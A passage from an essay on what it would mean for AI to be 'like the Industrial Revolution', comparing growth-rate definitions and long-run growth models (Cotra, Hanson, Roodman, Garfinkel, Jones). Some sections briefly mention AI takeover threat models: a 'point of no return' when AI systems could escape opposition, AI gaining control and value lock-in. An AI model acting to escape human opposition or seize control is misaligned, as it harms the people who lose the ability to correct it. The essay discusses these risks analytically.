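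The factor of 2.5 is for productivity in one country, and the other two are for income across the world. Still, the three factors explain much of the gap between 2.3 and ten. Each compares one period with the period just before it, and their product is about 11.6. Cotra measured across more than one step of the acceleration, while Ye and colleagues assume that AI will bring one more step of the usual size.

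The 530 in the table overstates their scenario for two reasons. In their model, growth takes the rest of the century to reach 4.1%, whereas the formula applies the higher rate immediately. Their factor also applies to growth in output per person, not to total growth. If the economy's 3% growth consists of about 2% growth per person and 1% population growth, multiplying only the growth per person gives 4.6%. Total growth is then about 5.6%, and the economy reaches about 395 after 25 years.

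Ye and colleagues still call the result "explosive economic growth". At 4.1% a year, income per person doubles in 17 years. Davidson's explosive growth would double the whole economy about six times or more in that period, so the same term covers very different growth rates. The growth rate also affects Ye and colleagues' conclusions. They find that if climate policy stays weak, the modest kind of AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the revolutionary kind adds 0.8°C. If they had multiplied growth by ten, income per person would have been growing by 18% a year in 2100, and the model would have projected a very different world.

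Economists have also proposed a threshold between these two, but for productivity instead of output. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth at least three- to fivefold. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the paper describes an increase "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". Taken literally, an increase *by* three times the average would bring growth to four times the average, but the natural reading is a three- to fivefold rise.

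To compare this with the other definitions, one has to convert TFP growth into output growth. In the earlier accounting example, where output grows by 3% a year, TFP grows by about 1.33%. Three to five times that is 4% to 6.7%. If capital and labour went on growing as before, output would grow by 5.7% to 8.3% a year. But a faster-growing economy also invests more. Once capital grows as fast as output, the accounting formula becomes:

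growth of output = growth of TFP / (1 − α) + growth of labour

With α still at a third, output growth then settles at 7% to 11%. After 25 years at those rates, the economy would reach between about 540 and 1,360.

The lower end is almost the same as 2.3 times today's output growth, even though "threefold" sounds larger than "2.3 times". The upper end is still far below Cotra's threshold. To reach 30% growth in this accounting, TFP would have to grow more than fourteen times as fast as it does now. (If machines replaced labour altogether, the accounting itself would change.)

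Brynjolfsson and his co-authors knew of the higher threshold. A 2024 draft of the agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, lists growth of at least 30% a year among the definitions others had proposed. It also notes that no single value of one indicator would necessarily mark a sharp boundary. That seems sensible for research, but a forecaster will still need to choose a specific value to tell whether a prediction has come true.

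### Added points and gains in size

Most published forecasts of AI's economic effect are in percentage points. Ye and colleagues collected several to calibrate their modest scenario. At the low end, Haskel expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.5 points to annual TFP growth. Filippucci and Schief expect 0.25 to 0.6 points in rich countries over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel expect 0.68 to 1.3 points over the next decade. Near the top, Baily and colleagues expect 1.5 or 1.96 points for the United States.

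None of these is a forecast of a new industrial revolution in Cotra's sense. But several of them match or exceed the rise of 0.5 to 0.65 percentage points in most of the historical estimates for output per person. Aghion and Bunel's forecast could therefore count as at least as big as the Industrial Revolution on the similar-rate reading, but as a small fraction of it on the multiplied-rate reading.

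Such labels correspond only loosely to the numbers, as Goldman Sachs's estimate shows. The bank expected generative AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. That is more than twice the percentage-point rise that most of the historical data show for the Industrial Revolution. Yet *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) describes it as roughly the same size as the increases that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

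The result also depends on how long the extra 1.5 points last. Goldman Sachs's estimate covers a decade. If output follows productivity, the example economy would grow by 4.5% a year for ten years and by 3% a year for the next fifteen, reaching about 242. If the extra points lasted all 25 years, it would reach about 301. The ten-year boost is a level effect, leaving the economy about 16% larger than it would have been without the boost.

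Other forecasters state the gain directly as an increase in the economy's size. In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. The company compares this case with studies in which AI as capable as people accelerates growth, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell how fast the economy will grow afterwards. If GDP is 32% above the path without AI and growth then returns to 3%, the economy in the example reaches about 276 after 25 years. One extra percentage point of growth throughout gives 267. Over 25 years, a large gain in the first few years and a barely noticeable acceleration can therefore produce economies of nearly the same size.

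### Hassabis's "ten times bigger, ten times faster"

Public claims about AI usually don't specify whether it would speed up economic growth or only make the economy larger. In the most quoted one, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (reported in Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*). He has since repeated the claim at Stanford, where he spoke of ten times the "impact" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). On the 20VC podcast, he explained the speed as change "unfolding over a decade instead of a century" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*).

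Hassabis doesn't mention GDP in any of these remarks, and he may have had medicine or science in mind as much as income. Anyone who turns the remarks into an economic forecast has to choose what to measure.

The speed is the easier half of the comparison to turn into numbers. If British output tripled in 80 years, the same change at ten times the speed takes 8 years, and growth is 3^(1/8) − 1, or about 15% a year. Using Hassabis's century instead, output rose about fivefold between 1760 and 1861, and a fivefold rise within ten years requires growth of about 17% a year. Both rates are about half of Cotra's 30%, even though she and Hassabis both multiply by ten, because she starts from today's pace and he starts from the slower pace of the Industrial Revolution.

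Growth after the eight years is a separate assumption. If the economy triples and growth then returns to 3%, the economy reaches about 500 in year 25, compared with about 3,100 if growth continues at 15%. A change that unfolds "over a decade" sounds more like the first case, in which the fast growth is temporary.

"Ten times bigger" is much harder to pin down. In dollars it is undemanding, because ten times the gain of 1760 to 1840 is at most about $20 trillion, and the world economy adds more than that in five years at 3%. As a proportion, it has at least three meanings, and each gives a different growth rate when it happens within eight years:

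| What AI does in eight years | Output multiplies by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain as the Industrial Revolution, only faster | 3 | 15% |
| Ten times the percentage gain (2,000% instead of 200%) | 21 | 46% |
| Ten times the multiple (30 instead of 3) | 30 | 53% |
| Ten industrial revolutions, one after another | 59,049 | 295% |

The Decoder's headline, with its "ten industrial revolutions", best fits the last row, in which output nearly quadruples every year. After eight years at that rate, the world economy would produce more in a day than it now produces in a century. Hassabis probably did not mean this. The 46% and 53% rows are closer to a plain reading of his words, but they are also well above the 20% to 30% that Cotra and Davidson use to define the extreme case.

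## Choosing a reading: what "transformative" is meant to pick out

All three readings rest on something that did happen in the Industrial Revolution, so the choice between them depends on what the word "transformative" is for. Open Philanthropy introduced it to pick out rare events large enough to change a grantmaker's priorities. It can do that only if ordinary economic growth doesn't meet the definition. Many definitions are much looser. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* mentions some so broad that the effects AI already has on industries would count. Under those definitions, a prediction of transformative AI by 2035 is already true, so it tells readers nothing about what will happen by then.

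### Changes that should not qualify

The similar-gain reading is too broad. If a technology is transformative whenever the economy grows as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, computers qualified decades ago. On a generous estimate, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840. Between 1940 and 2020, as computers appeared and spread, it grew roughly thirtyfold. On DeLong's figures, it more than tripled between 1940 and 1965 alone. Political changes were also similar in scale. The United States began its rise during the Industrial Revolution, and the Soviet Union fell and China rose during the computer age.

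Open Philanthropy clearly didn't intend that, since Muehlhauser ranked the first industrial revolution far above the second and third, and people usually associate the third with computers.

A defender of the similar-gain reading could object that computers didn't cause all of that thirtyfold growth, since oil, medicine, trade and a growing population contributed too. It would be fairer to count only the gain that the technology itself caused, which for Britain's Industrial Revolution was a factor of roughly 2.5. But this version needs a deadline, because without one even a slight acceleration would qualify if it lasted. A technology that raised growth from 3% to 4% would make the economy 2.5 times as large as otherwise after about 95 years. A deadline turns the required gain into a required growth rate, which averages 6.9% if the gain has to arrive within 25 years and about 13% if it has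 to arrive within ten.

The similar-rate reading has the same weakness, because the world economy already grows about twice as fast as Britain did then. The version that adds percentage points is harder to dismiss, since going from 3% to 4% would be a real improvement. But world growth has changed by more than that without AI. Magnus Vinding, who doubts that growth will explode, points out in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that world growth averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and only about 3% in the 2010s. That fall of about two points is larger than the rise in growth in any of the estimates of total output for the Industrial Revolution. Growth of 4% would still be slower than in the 1960s, and economists would have trouble telling the effect of AI from that of a few good years in large developing countries.

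Growth of 20% to 30% a year would be unmistakable. Ramani and Wang note in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam engines, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet. Growth rates also separate the main eras of economic history. According to Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, world output grew by less than 0.01% a year before farming, by under 1% from the arrival of farming to that of industry, and by single-digit percentages since then. If the pattern continued, a fourth age would have sustained double-digit growth. Two transitions are too few to show that it will continue, but they suggest that a new era involves a change in the growth rate.

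If ordinary growth must not count as transformative, the definition must also exclude small multiples of past growth rates. Thirtyfold growth over eighty years is about 4.3% a year, roughly four times the nineteenth-century rate of 1.1%, so a definition that required only a doubling or tripling of that earlier rate would include the computer age. But this argument doesn't establish a factor of ten. World growth of 15% a year, five times today's rate, would be just as impossible to confuse with a good decade. The case for ten rests entirely on Cotra's historical figures.

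### Less time to adapt

A faster rate also matters because people have less time to adjust. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with defining transformative AI by a transition like the agricultural or industrial revolution "but occurring over a much shorter time period". His original definition doesn't mention a shorter period, but adding it makes explicit why many people worry. Output takes 37 years to triple at today's 3% a year, which is most of a career, but only a little over four years at 30%, which is less time than many students spend training for a profession.

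People and firms have usually needed decades to absorb a new technology. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives several American examples. Electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and completed the transition in the 1940s. Farmers in the Wheat Belt took up tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt needed another twenty years. Automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. Rinehart also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who calculated that a decade of 20% growth would compress about ninety years of progress into ten, given that output per person grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century. Clancy compares this to going from covered wagons to rocket ships in a decade.

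Rinehart concludes from these examples that growth of 20% won't happen if adoption always takes decades. The examples can also support the conclusion that if such growth did happen, laws, schools and pension systems would face as much change in ten years as they previously faced in ninety. That second conclusion is the reason to define "transformative" by speed, since someone who thinks explosive growth unlikely can still agree that it would be a different kind of event.

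Safety researchers also care about speed, because they want to know how long the world will have between the first obvious effects of powerful AI and the most dangerous systems. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring this with world output. In his "slow takeoff", the economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in one year. People would then have several years of plainly abnormal growth as a warning.

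Growth in output per person is the better measure for questions about adaptation. An economy that grows because its population grows can build more of the same houses and shops without anyone having to learn a new job.

### Opposite headlines, similar forecasts

Arguments about transformative AI often mix up what the words mean, what will happen and what matters most. Rinehart, like Ramani and Wang, uses the record of earlier technologies to cast doubt on a radical acceleration. Yet Rinehart's headline calls transformative growth likely, while Ramani and Wang's calls transformative AI "really, really hard to achieve". They mainly differ over how much change should be called transformative.

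Rinehart's standard is that "a mere simple doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking", with no need for explosive growth. He is right that a sudden doubling would change people's lives enormously, but he doesn't say how long his doubling would take, and whether it differs from ordinary growth depends on that. At the twentieth century's rate of 2% a year, output per person doubles every 35 years anyway. A doubling within ten years would require growth of 7.2% a year, which no leading economy has sustained. That would be transformative under a moderate growth-rate definition, such as the three- to fivefold rise in TFP growth that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors chose, but it would fall well short of Cotra's definition.

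His case against explosive growth is a forecast, and it could be right however we define the terms. He argues that growth of 30% a year would require adoption without friction, with data centres getting permits instantly and firms and consumers changing their habits at once. That overstates the requirement. Adoption would have to be very fast, but some delays would only postpone the growth or reduce it. How much they would reduce it is a question for growth theory.

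People who agree on a definition can still disagree about the future. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu and Clancy debated explosive growth using the same definition, which required the faster growth to last at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of it at 65% if AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people now do. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability near the low end of the explosive range, although he thought it very likely that growth would pick up.

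How much a scenario matters is a separate question from how likely it is. Some people argue that forecasters should give extra weight to explosive growth because the stakes would be so high. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, replies that even if such scenarios deserved priority, this would not make them more probable. He also questions whether they deserve it, since slower growth would leave people more time to learn how to influence the outcome. In the longer essay he warns against the opposite mistake, citing evidence that people tend to ignore the hypothesis they find less plausible when they make decisions. Someone who gives explosive growth a 15% chance should still take it into account when planning.

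### Transformation while growth stays ordinary

A growth-rate definition leaves out some futures that most people would call transformed. Suppose world growth fell to 1% a year and AI improved gradually for another 150 years. The economy would end up only about 4.5 times its present size, and growth would never have accelerated. Yet by then AI might be making most important decisions. It might also have enabled value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. Vinding argues that this could happen under slow growth as well as fast.

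He adds that if civilisation eventually spreads through space at close to the speed of light, growing at about 3% until then instead of as fast as physics permits would delay that expansion by a few hundred or at most a few thousand years. The delay is trivial compared with the billions of years that might follow. The values civilisation takes into space would matter far more than how fast it grew beforehand.

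In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Sam Hammond considers sustained growth far above 3% implausible for an economy at the technological frontier. But he expects an "intelligence explosion" that will speed up science and technology and make the future radically different from the present. On his view, even a large acceleration in research might show up only weakly in GDP.

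These objections are correct about what could matter. Cotra allowed, in a footnote, that AI could be transformative without GDP behaving as her definition describes. But if we widen the definition to include any AI that leads to "a qualitatively different future", nobody can say which observations would show that a forecast had failed. It is clearer to forecast lock-in separately. Someone who worries about AI gaining control in a slowly growing economy doesn't need the Industrial Revolution's growth figures, and shouldn't cite them as evidence.

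Vinding also questions when software counts as the cause of growth. Growth might rise tenfold while software kept its current share of the economy, with cheap energy and better machines expanding alongside it. Software would be necessary for that growth, but so would electricity.

A smaller effect would be at least as hard to attribute to AI. Economists can dispute for years whether an extra half point of growth came from a new technology or an economic recovery. If growth accelerated tenfold, few causes other than AI could explain it, since fusion power and space mining seem unlikely to have such an effect within the next two decades. A forecaster can also avoid most of the attribution problem by predicting the growth itself and giving a separate probability that AI will be its main cause.

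### When growth comes too late as a signal

Some AI forecasters object that world output is a poor guide to when AI becomes decisive. They care about a "point of no return". The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* describes this as the day when people working to reduce the risks of AI lose most of their ability to do so.

Faster economic growth and the point of no return, when AI systems or the people who control them could escape opposition, would both result from AI's abilities after some delay. But the two may require different abilities and involve different delays, so anyone who uses growth to date the point of no return has to show that the abilities and delays match.

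AI could have major political effects before it speeds up growth. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Faster growth would require companies to design new products, test them and build factories, which takes years. Power can change hands sooner, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival governments might also keep their best systems out of the market, or AI-generated persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safeguards. In other cases growth would come first. A highly capable system might face such strict limits, or be so expensive to run, that weaker and cheaper AI had already transformed the economy before it gained any influence. The objection requires only that the order be uncertain.

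European colonialism seems to offer a precedent for transformative change that comes before rapid economic growth. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world output didn't begin to grow quickly until around 1850. If AI resembles that period, the decisive events could be over before anything unusual appears in world GDP.

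But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because population growth had sped up well before 1850, most visibly in the United Kingdom, one of the conquering countries. On Maddison's figures, the UK's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. World population growth also roughly doubled after 1500, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. World output is still a poor early warning, but the UK figures suggest that growth in the leading economies might give more notice.

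The more extreme version of the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects growth to look fairly ordinary until a sudden catastrophe. If he is right, economic forecasts could be accurate every year until the catastrophe kills everyone. People with very different views of AI can also give the same answer to a question about growth. Yudkowsky and Rinehart could both say that the world economy will not be growing by 30% a year a decade from now, Yudkowsky because he expects a disaster first and Rinehart because he expects firms to adapt slowly.

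*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts how AI might affect world GDP per person up to 2050, and the same limit applies there. Its five scenarios include modest growth, widespread adoption of AI, an intelligence explosion and human extinction. The chart shows how widely expectations differ, but GDP per person has no meaning in the extinction scenario.

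The point of no return is more relevant to deciding when safety work has to be finished, but it is much harder to observe. As the forum post acknowledges, people might lose their influence gradually, and forecasting that loss has to start with forecasting narrower events. A discussion of *Broad timelines*, another essay on the forum, centered on this conflict between relevance and measurability. One participant wanted milestones that people could measure without controversy and complained that phrases such as "permanently unemployable" were unclear. The reply was that no crisp definition served the purpose, which was to find the date by which AI-related work must have had its effect.

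### Where the line falls

People have also objected to Cotra's lower limit of 20% a year. Growth of 18% a year for twenty years would fall below it but make the economy about 27 times as large, while growth of 20% for four years would reach it but only double the economy. Some people who debate these forecasts suspect that such borderline cases explain part of their disagreement about whether human-level AI would be transformative. If one person counts ten years of growth at 10% as transformative and another doesn't, they can give very different probabilities while expecting the same future.

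Any exact cutoff will produce oddities like these, just as a legal age of adulthood does. The remedy is to state how long the growth must last as well as how fast it must be. Besiroglu and Clancy required at least a decade. A minimum duration also excludes the rebound after a recession or a war. The exact percentage then matters less, as long as it lies far outside the range of the past century.

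### A test for each purpose

The growth-rate reading, with a multiple large enough to exclude the post-war decades, is the right one for most economic uses of the comparison. It suits questions that depend on the pace of change, such as whether public debt will become easier to repay, how fast electricity demand might rise, or whether schools will be training students for jobs that still exist when they graduate. It also gives economists and AI researchers a shared claim that they can test with ordinary statistics.

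Other purposes need other tests. A finance ministry budgeting for the next five years, on the assumption that AI stays roughly as it is today, needs an estimate of the added growth in percentage points or of the one-time gain in output. Calling the result transformative adds nothing to that estimate. Climate researchers need the size of the economy as well as its growth rate, because emissions depend on total output. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth would probably outweigh any savings from more efficient technology.

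Safety researchers who want to know how long they have should forecast abilities directly. Karnofsky's later work did this with "PASTA", his name for AI systems that can essentially automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His definition leaves open how much faster progress would become. Under Vinding's model of gradual progress, for example, research could become fully automated over many years while growth stayed at a familiar rate. People concerned with who will control the future need to consider political and military power, which growth figures don't measure.

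A forecaster who chooses the growth-rate reading should state it in a form that others can check. "AI will be like the Industrial Revolution" might become "world output per person will grow by an average of at least 15% a year over some ten-year period that begins before 2045".

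## Checking the choice against other large changes in economic history

A forecaster who multiplies today's growth rate by a historical factor assumes that AI is like the events the factor came from. Most inventions, including very important ones such as electricity, the car and the computer, left the growth rate roughly unchanged. A large multiple is reasonable to expect if AI resembles the start of farming and the start of industry, but if it resembles these other inventions, the best guess is that growth will continue at about the old rate.

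### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, whose estimate of 45% annual growth stood apart in the Council of Economic Advisers' table, has made the most explicit case for grouping AI with farming and industry. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) extends DeLong's series for world output back to two million years BCE, using estimates of early population, and finds that three steady growth rates are enough to reproduce it. Each rate describes an era in which output doubles at regular intervals.

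| Era | Output doubles every | Growth per year | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 144 times |

The 6.3 years looks wrong, since world output has never doubled that fast. Hanson's explanation is that the change from farming to industry is slow and still unfinished, so that present growth is a blend of the two rates. He combined the eras with the formula

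output = (F^a + I^a)^(1/a)

where F is what the farming mode would produce, I is what the industrial mode would produce, and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. Farmers competed with hunters for the same land, and for that change Hanson estimated a at 2.4, which gives a sharp switch. Industry and farming helped each other (better farm tools freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools), and there he got 0.094, which gives a very gradual one.

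Hanson then assumed that the next change would be like the earlier ones. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by factors like those in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year, far faster than under Cotra's tenfold acceleration. Hanson knew this sounded extreme, and in the abstract of another version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century.

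The caution is warranted, because a different curve through the same data gives a very different forecast. When Hanson simply added the eras together, he needed a fourth era to get a good fit, with output doubling every 58 years from about 1730 and every 15 years from about 1903. The change from farming to industry then splits into two smaller jumps in the growth rate, about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, just below Cotra's range. The average errors of the two curves are 1.7% and 1.8%, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

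The date of the next change is even less certain. Hanson estimated it by assuming that the industrial era would last for as many doublings as an earlier era. His estimates include 1963, 1976 and 1996 and run as late as 2162, depending on which earlier era he used and how he counted.

Hanson restated the argument ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using rounder doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, and put the next doubling time at a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by his two factors, 250 and 60, gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range comes only from using the older figure of 6.3 years. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, but it shows how freely the figures in this argument change.

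Hanson's account is useful for choosing a comparison because it also covers the inventions that did not speed up growth. He treats fire, writing, plastics and computers as changes within an era. He points out that growth in world output was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology of those decades visibly changed it. Each switch between eras took less time than output had previously needed to double, which meant a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry. Output now doubles every 15 to 25 years, so if the pattern held again, a new era would be established within about two decades.

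### Roodman's single rule

David Roodman, who worked on the question for Open Philanthropy, tried to do without eras. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one rule to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random part, the rule is

g = s × Y^B

where Y is world output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is 0, Y^B is always 1 and the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Any B above 0 makes a larger economy grow faster than a smaller one, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

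The table uses the earlier example of an economy of size 100 that is growing at 3% now. It gives the growth rate at each size and the year the economy reaches that size.

| Output | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, year 0 | 3%, year 0 | 3%, year 0 |
| 200 | 3%, year 23 | 4.4%, year 19 | 6%, year 17 |
| 400 | 3%, year 46 | 6.4%, year 32 | 12%, year 25 |
| 800 | 3%, year 69 | 9.4%, year 41 | 24%, year 29 |
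| 1,600 | 3%, year 92 | 13.8%, year 47 | 48%, year 31 |
| Infinite | never | year 61 | year 33 |

The last row is correct because the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion when B is above 0. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite number of years, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

Roodman expects B to be positive because people can use the same idea any number of times. He imagines an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple all four, which multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because part of output goes into technology, and better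 technology raises the return on everything else.

Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world output. With that value, and random shocks added to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, his model reaches infinite output in 2047, give or take 16 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a steeper pattern in DeLong's data, with growth rates rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put B near 1.

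Nobody, including Roodman, expects output to become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The projection soon failed, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Roodman thinks an infinite result means that a model is being used outside the range where it works. The time that real inventions take to spread is enough on its own to prevent infinite output. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the result as evidence that the economy's long-run path is unstable and that another explosion, most plausibly through AI, is a real possibility.

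He also checked how well the rule fits. For each date, he used only the earlier data to simulate many possible paths up to that date. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The Industrial Revolution was therefore too large and sudden to fit a smooth rule with random noise. Output at all four data points since 1990 was low compared with the simulated paths.

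Growth in recent decades has been far below what Roodman's and Hanson's models imply. Roodman's fitted curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. On his figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. In Hanson's preferred version, the industrial mode overtook the farming mode in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between their two rates, at 5% to 6% a year. Both models have growth still accelerating at the end of the twentieth century, but actual growth stopped accelerating around 1960.

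Falling birth rates are the most likely reason growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more new ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened once families in richer countries chose to have fewer children and output went into higher incomes instead. If machines could do research, output could again buy more researchers, so people who take Roodman's curve seriously tend to think AI would restart the loop.

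### How much the early data can support

Both accounts rely on figures for periods that left almost no records. Hanson based his hunting era on two population estimates, one for two million BCE and one he dated to 750,000 BCE, and on the usual scholarly assumption of four million people in 10,000 BCE. DeLong also derived his early output figures from population, so they contain little independent information about the economy.

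In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, examined the farming period in more detail. He considered Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population estimates up to 1700, he found that B could plausibly have been anything from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, so the estimates are compatible with steady growth throughout.

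An error in a single population estimate can create or remove an apparent acceleration in growth. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 250 million in year 1 and 1 billion in 1800. Population then grew by 0.041% a year before year 1 and by 0.077% a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. But the estimate for year 1 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the true figure was 375 million, the later rate was only 1.2 times the earlier one, and if it was 167 million, the later rate was 2.7 times as high.

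Garfinkel leans towards a different account, in which the Industrial Revolution was a one-time change of phase. Some barrier disappeared, or a new feedback began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one within a few centuries. He thinks most prominent economic historians hold some version of this view. It fits the fact that the Revolution began in Britain. If more people meant more ideas and therefore faster economic growth, the Revolution was likelier to begin in China, which had something like thirty times as many people. Growth before industry also seems to have had other sources, such as new crops, drained marshes and wider markets, and to have been limited by land and muscle power until coal removed those limits.

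Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year-doubling test for a slow takeoff, objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the population figures for year 1 are too poor to show an acceleration. But he argued that an account of history with two sudden jumps has more adjustable numbers than a smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is false. He also argued that in the period with the best data, from 1500 onwards, growth kept climbing for centuries, which looks more like a continuous acceleration than a switch between two steady rates. The British evidence partly supports him, since growth there rose in several steps between about 1600 and the late nineteenth century.

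In his reply, Roodman concedes that it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are behind us. But he thinks Garfinkel was wrong to test whether B equals 1, because any value above 0 eventually makes growth explode. He also argues that a history of episodes is no more reassuring, because Hanson's model consists entirely of episodes and predicts a doubling time of weeks in the next one, and the episode after that could arrive within days.

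Garfinkel seems right to me about the data before 1500, so 0.55 can't be treated as a measured constant. His point does less to weaken the broader expectation.

Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than in any earlier period, and that if a new mode of growth caused this, a still faster mode might be possible. The phase-change view removes the reason to think that acceleration will resume by itself, but whether AI could bring about another change of phase remains open.

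### Electricity, cars and computers

The record since 1870 is much better, and it supports the opposite conclusion. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2016) plots income per person in the United States against a line rising by 2% a year. Income rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, measured in 2009 dollars, and never strayed from the line for long. Even after the Great Depression, which cut income by almost a fifth in four years, it was back on the line about a decade later.

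In 1870 Americans barely used electricity. Over the next 150 years they adopted electric motors, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Jones (2025) observed in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, that none of these moved growth away from 2%. Computers are the most striking case. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Jones's 2026 article, which Conversable Economist (2026) summarises. Someone who knew this in the early 1970s would probably not have forecast another fifty years of 2% growth.

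Growth has varied somewhat around the line, and this variation helps in comparing the readings. Growth in income per person rose from 1.82% a year in 1973–1995 to 2.55% in 1995–2001, as firms bought computers and went online, and then fell to 1.72% in 2001–2007. The rise of 0.73 percentage points is larger than most estimates of the rise in per-person growth during the Industrial Revolution. The percentage-point version of the similar-rate reading would therefore count the dot-com boom as an industrial revolution, even though it lasted only six years. A multiple describes the boom's importance much better, since growth was only 1.4 times its earlier rate.

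Productivity was less steady than income. Jones's figures show output per hour at American businesses growing by 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.6% from 1973 to 1990. Income per person slowed less, partly because a larger share of the population took paid work. TFP growth slowed more. Freethink's *If progress has stalled, we need to know why* puts it at 1.89% a year for 1920–1970 and close to 0.5% since, apart from a better decade around 2000. The earlier rate is almost four times the recent one, so a return to the productivity growth of the age of electricity and cars would meet Brynjolfsson and his co-authors' threshold for transformative AI, a three- to fivefold rise.

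The choice of country also matters, because growth in world income per person did speed up after 1900. In Hanson's four-era fit, world output moves to its fastest growth mode in about 1903, as electricity and cars were spreading. Much of that acceleration came from countries catching up by adopting technologies the leaders already had. The American figures are therefore the better guide to how an invention affects growth in a country already at the technological frontier. A forecast for the world also has to allow for catching up, which AI might make faster.

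### Large changes in life, ordinary growth figures

The economist Tyler Cowen used the same decades to answer a forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2% or 3% a year to more than 20% within ten years. In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, he followed DeLong and treated the changes that began around 1870 as the true industrial revolution. Fifty years later, people lived in an entirely different world, with electricity, consumer goods and fast travel. But Cowen knew of no extreme figures for output or productivity during those years, and the figures he had seen looked "mediocre".

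Jones's numbers support him. Income per person grew by an average of 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929, slightly below the long-run trend, and at that rate it multiplies by only 2.4 in fifty years. Cowen suspects that the statistics are at fault, and asks whether changes in kind will always exceed our ability to measure them. His suspicion has some merit, because price indices measure the value of new goods poorly, and nobody in 1870 could have bought a telephone call or antibiotics at any price.

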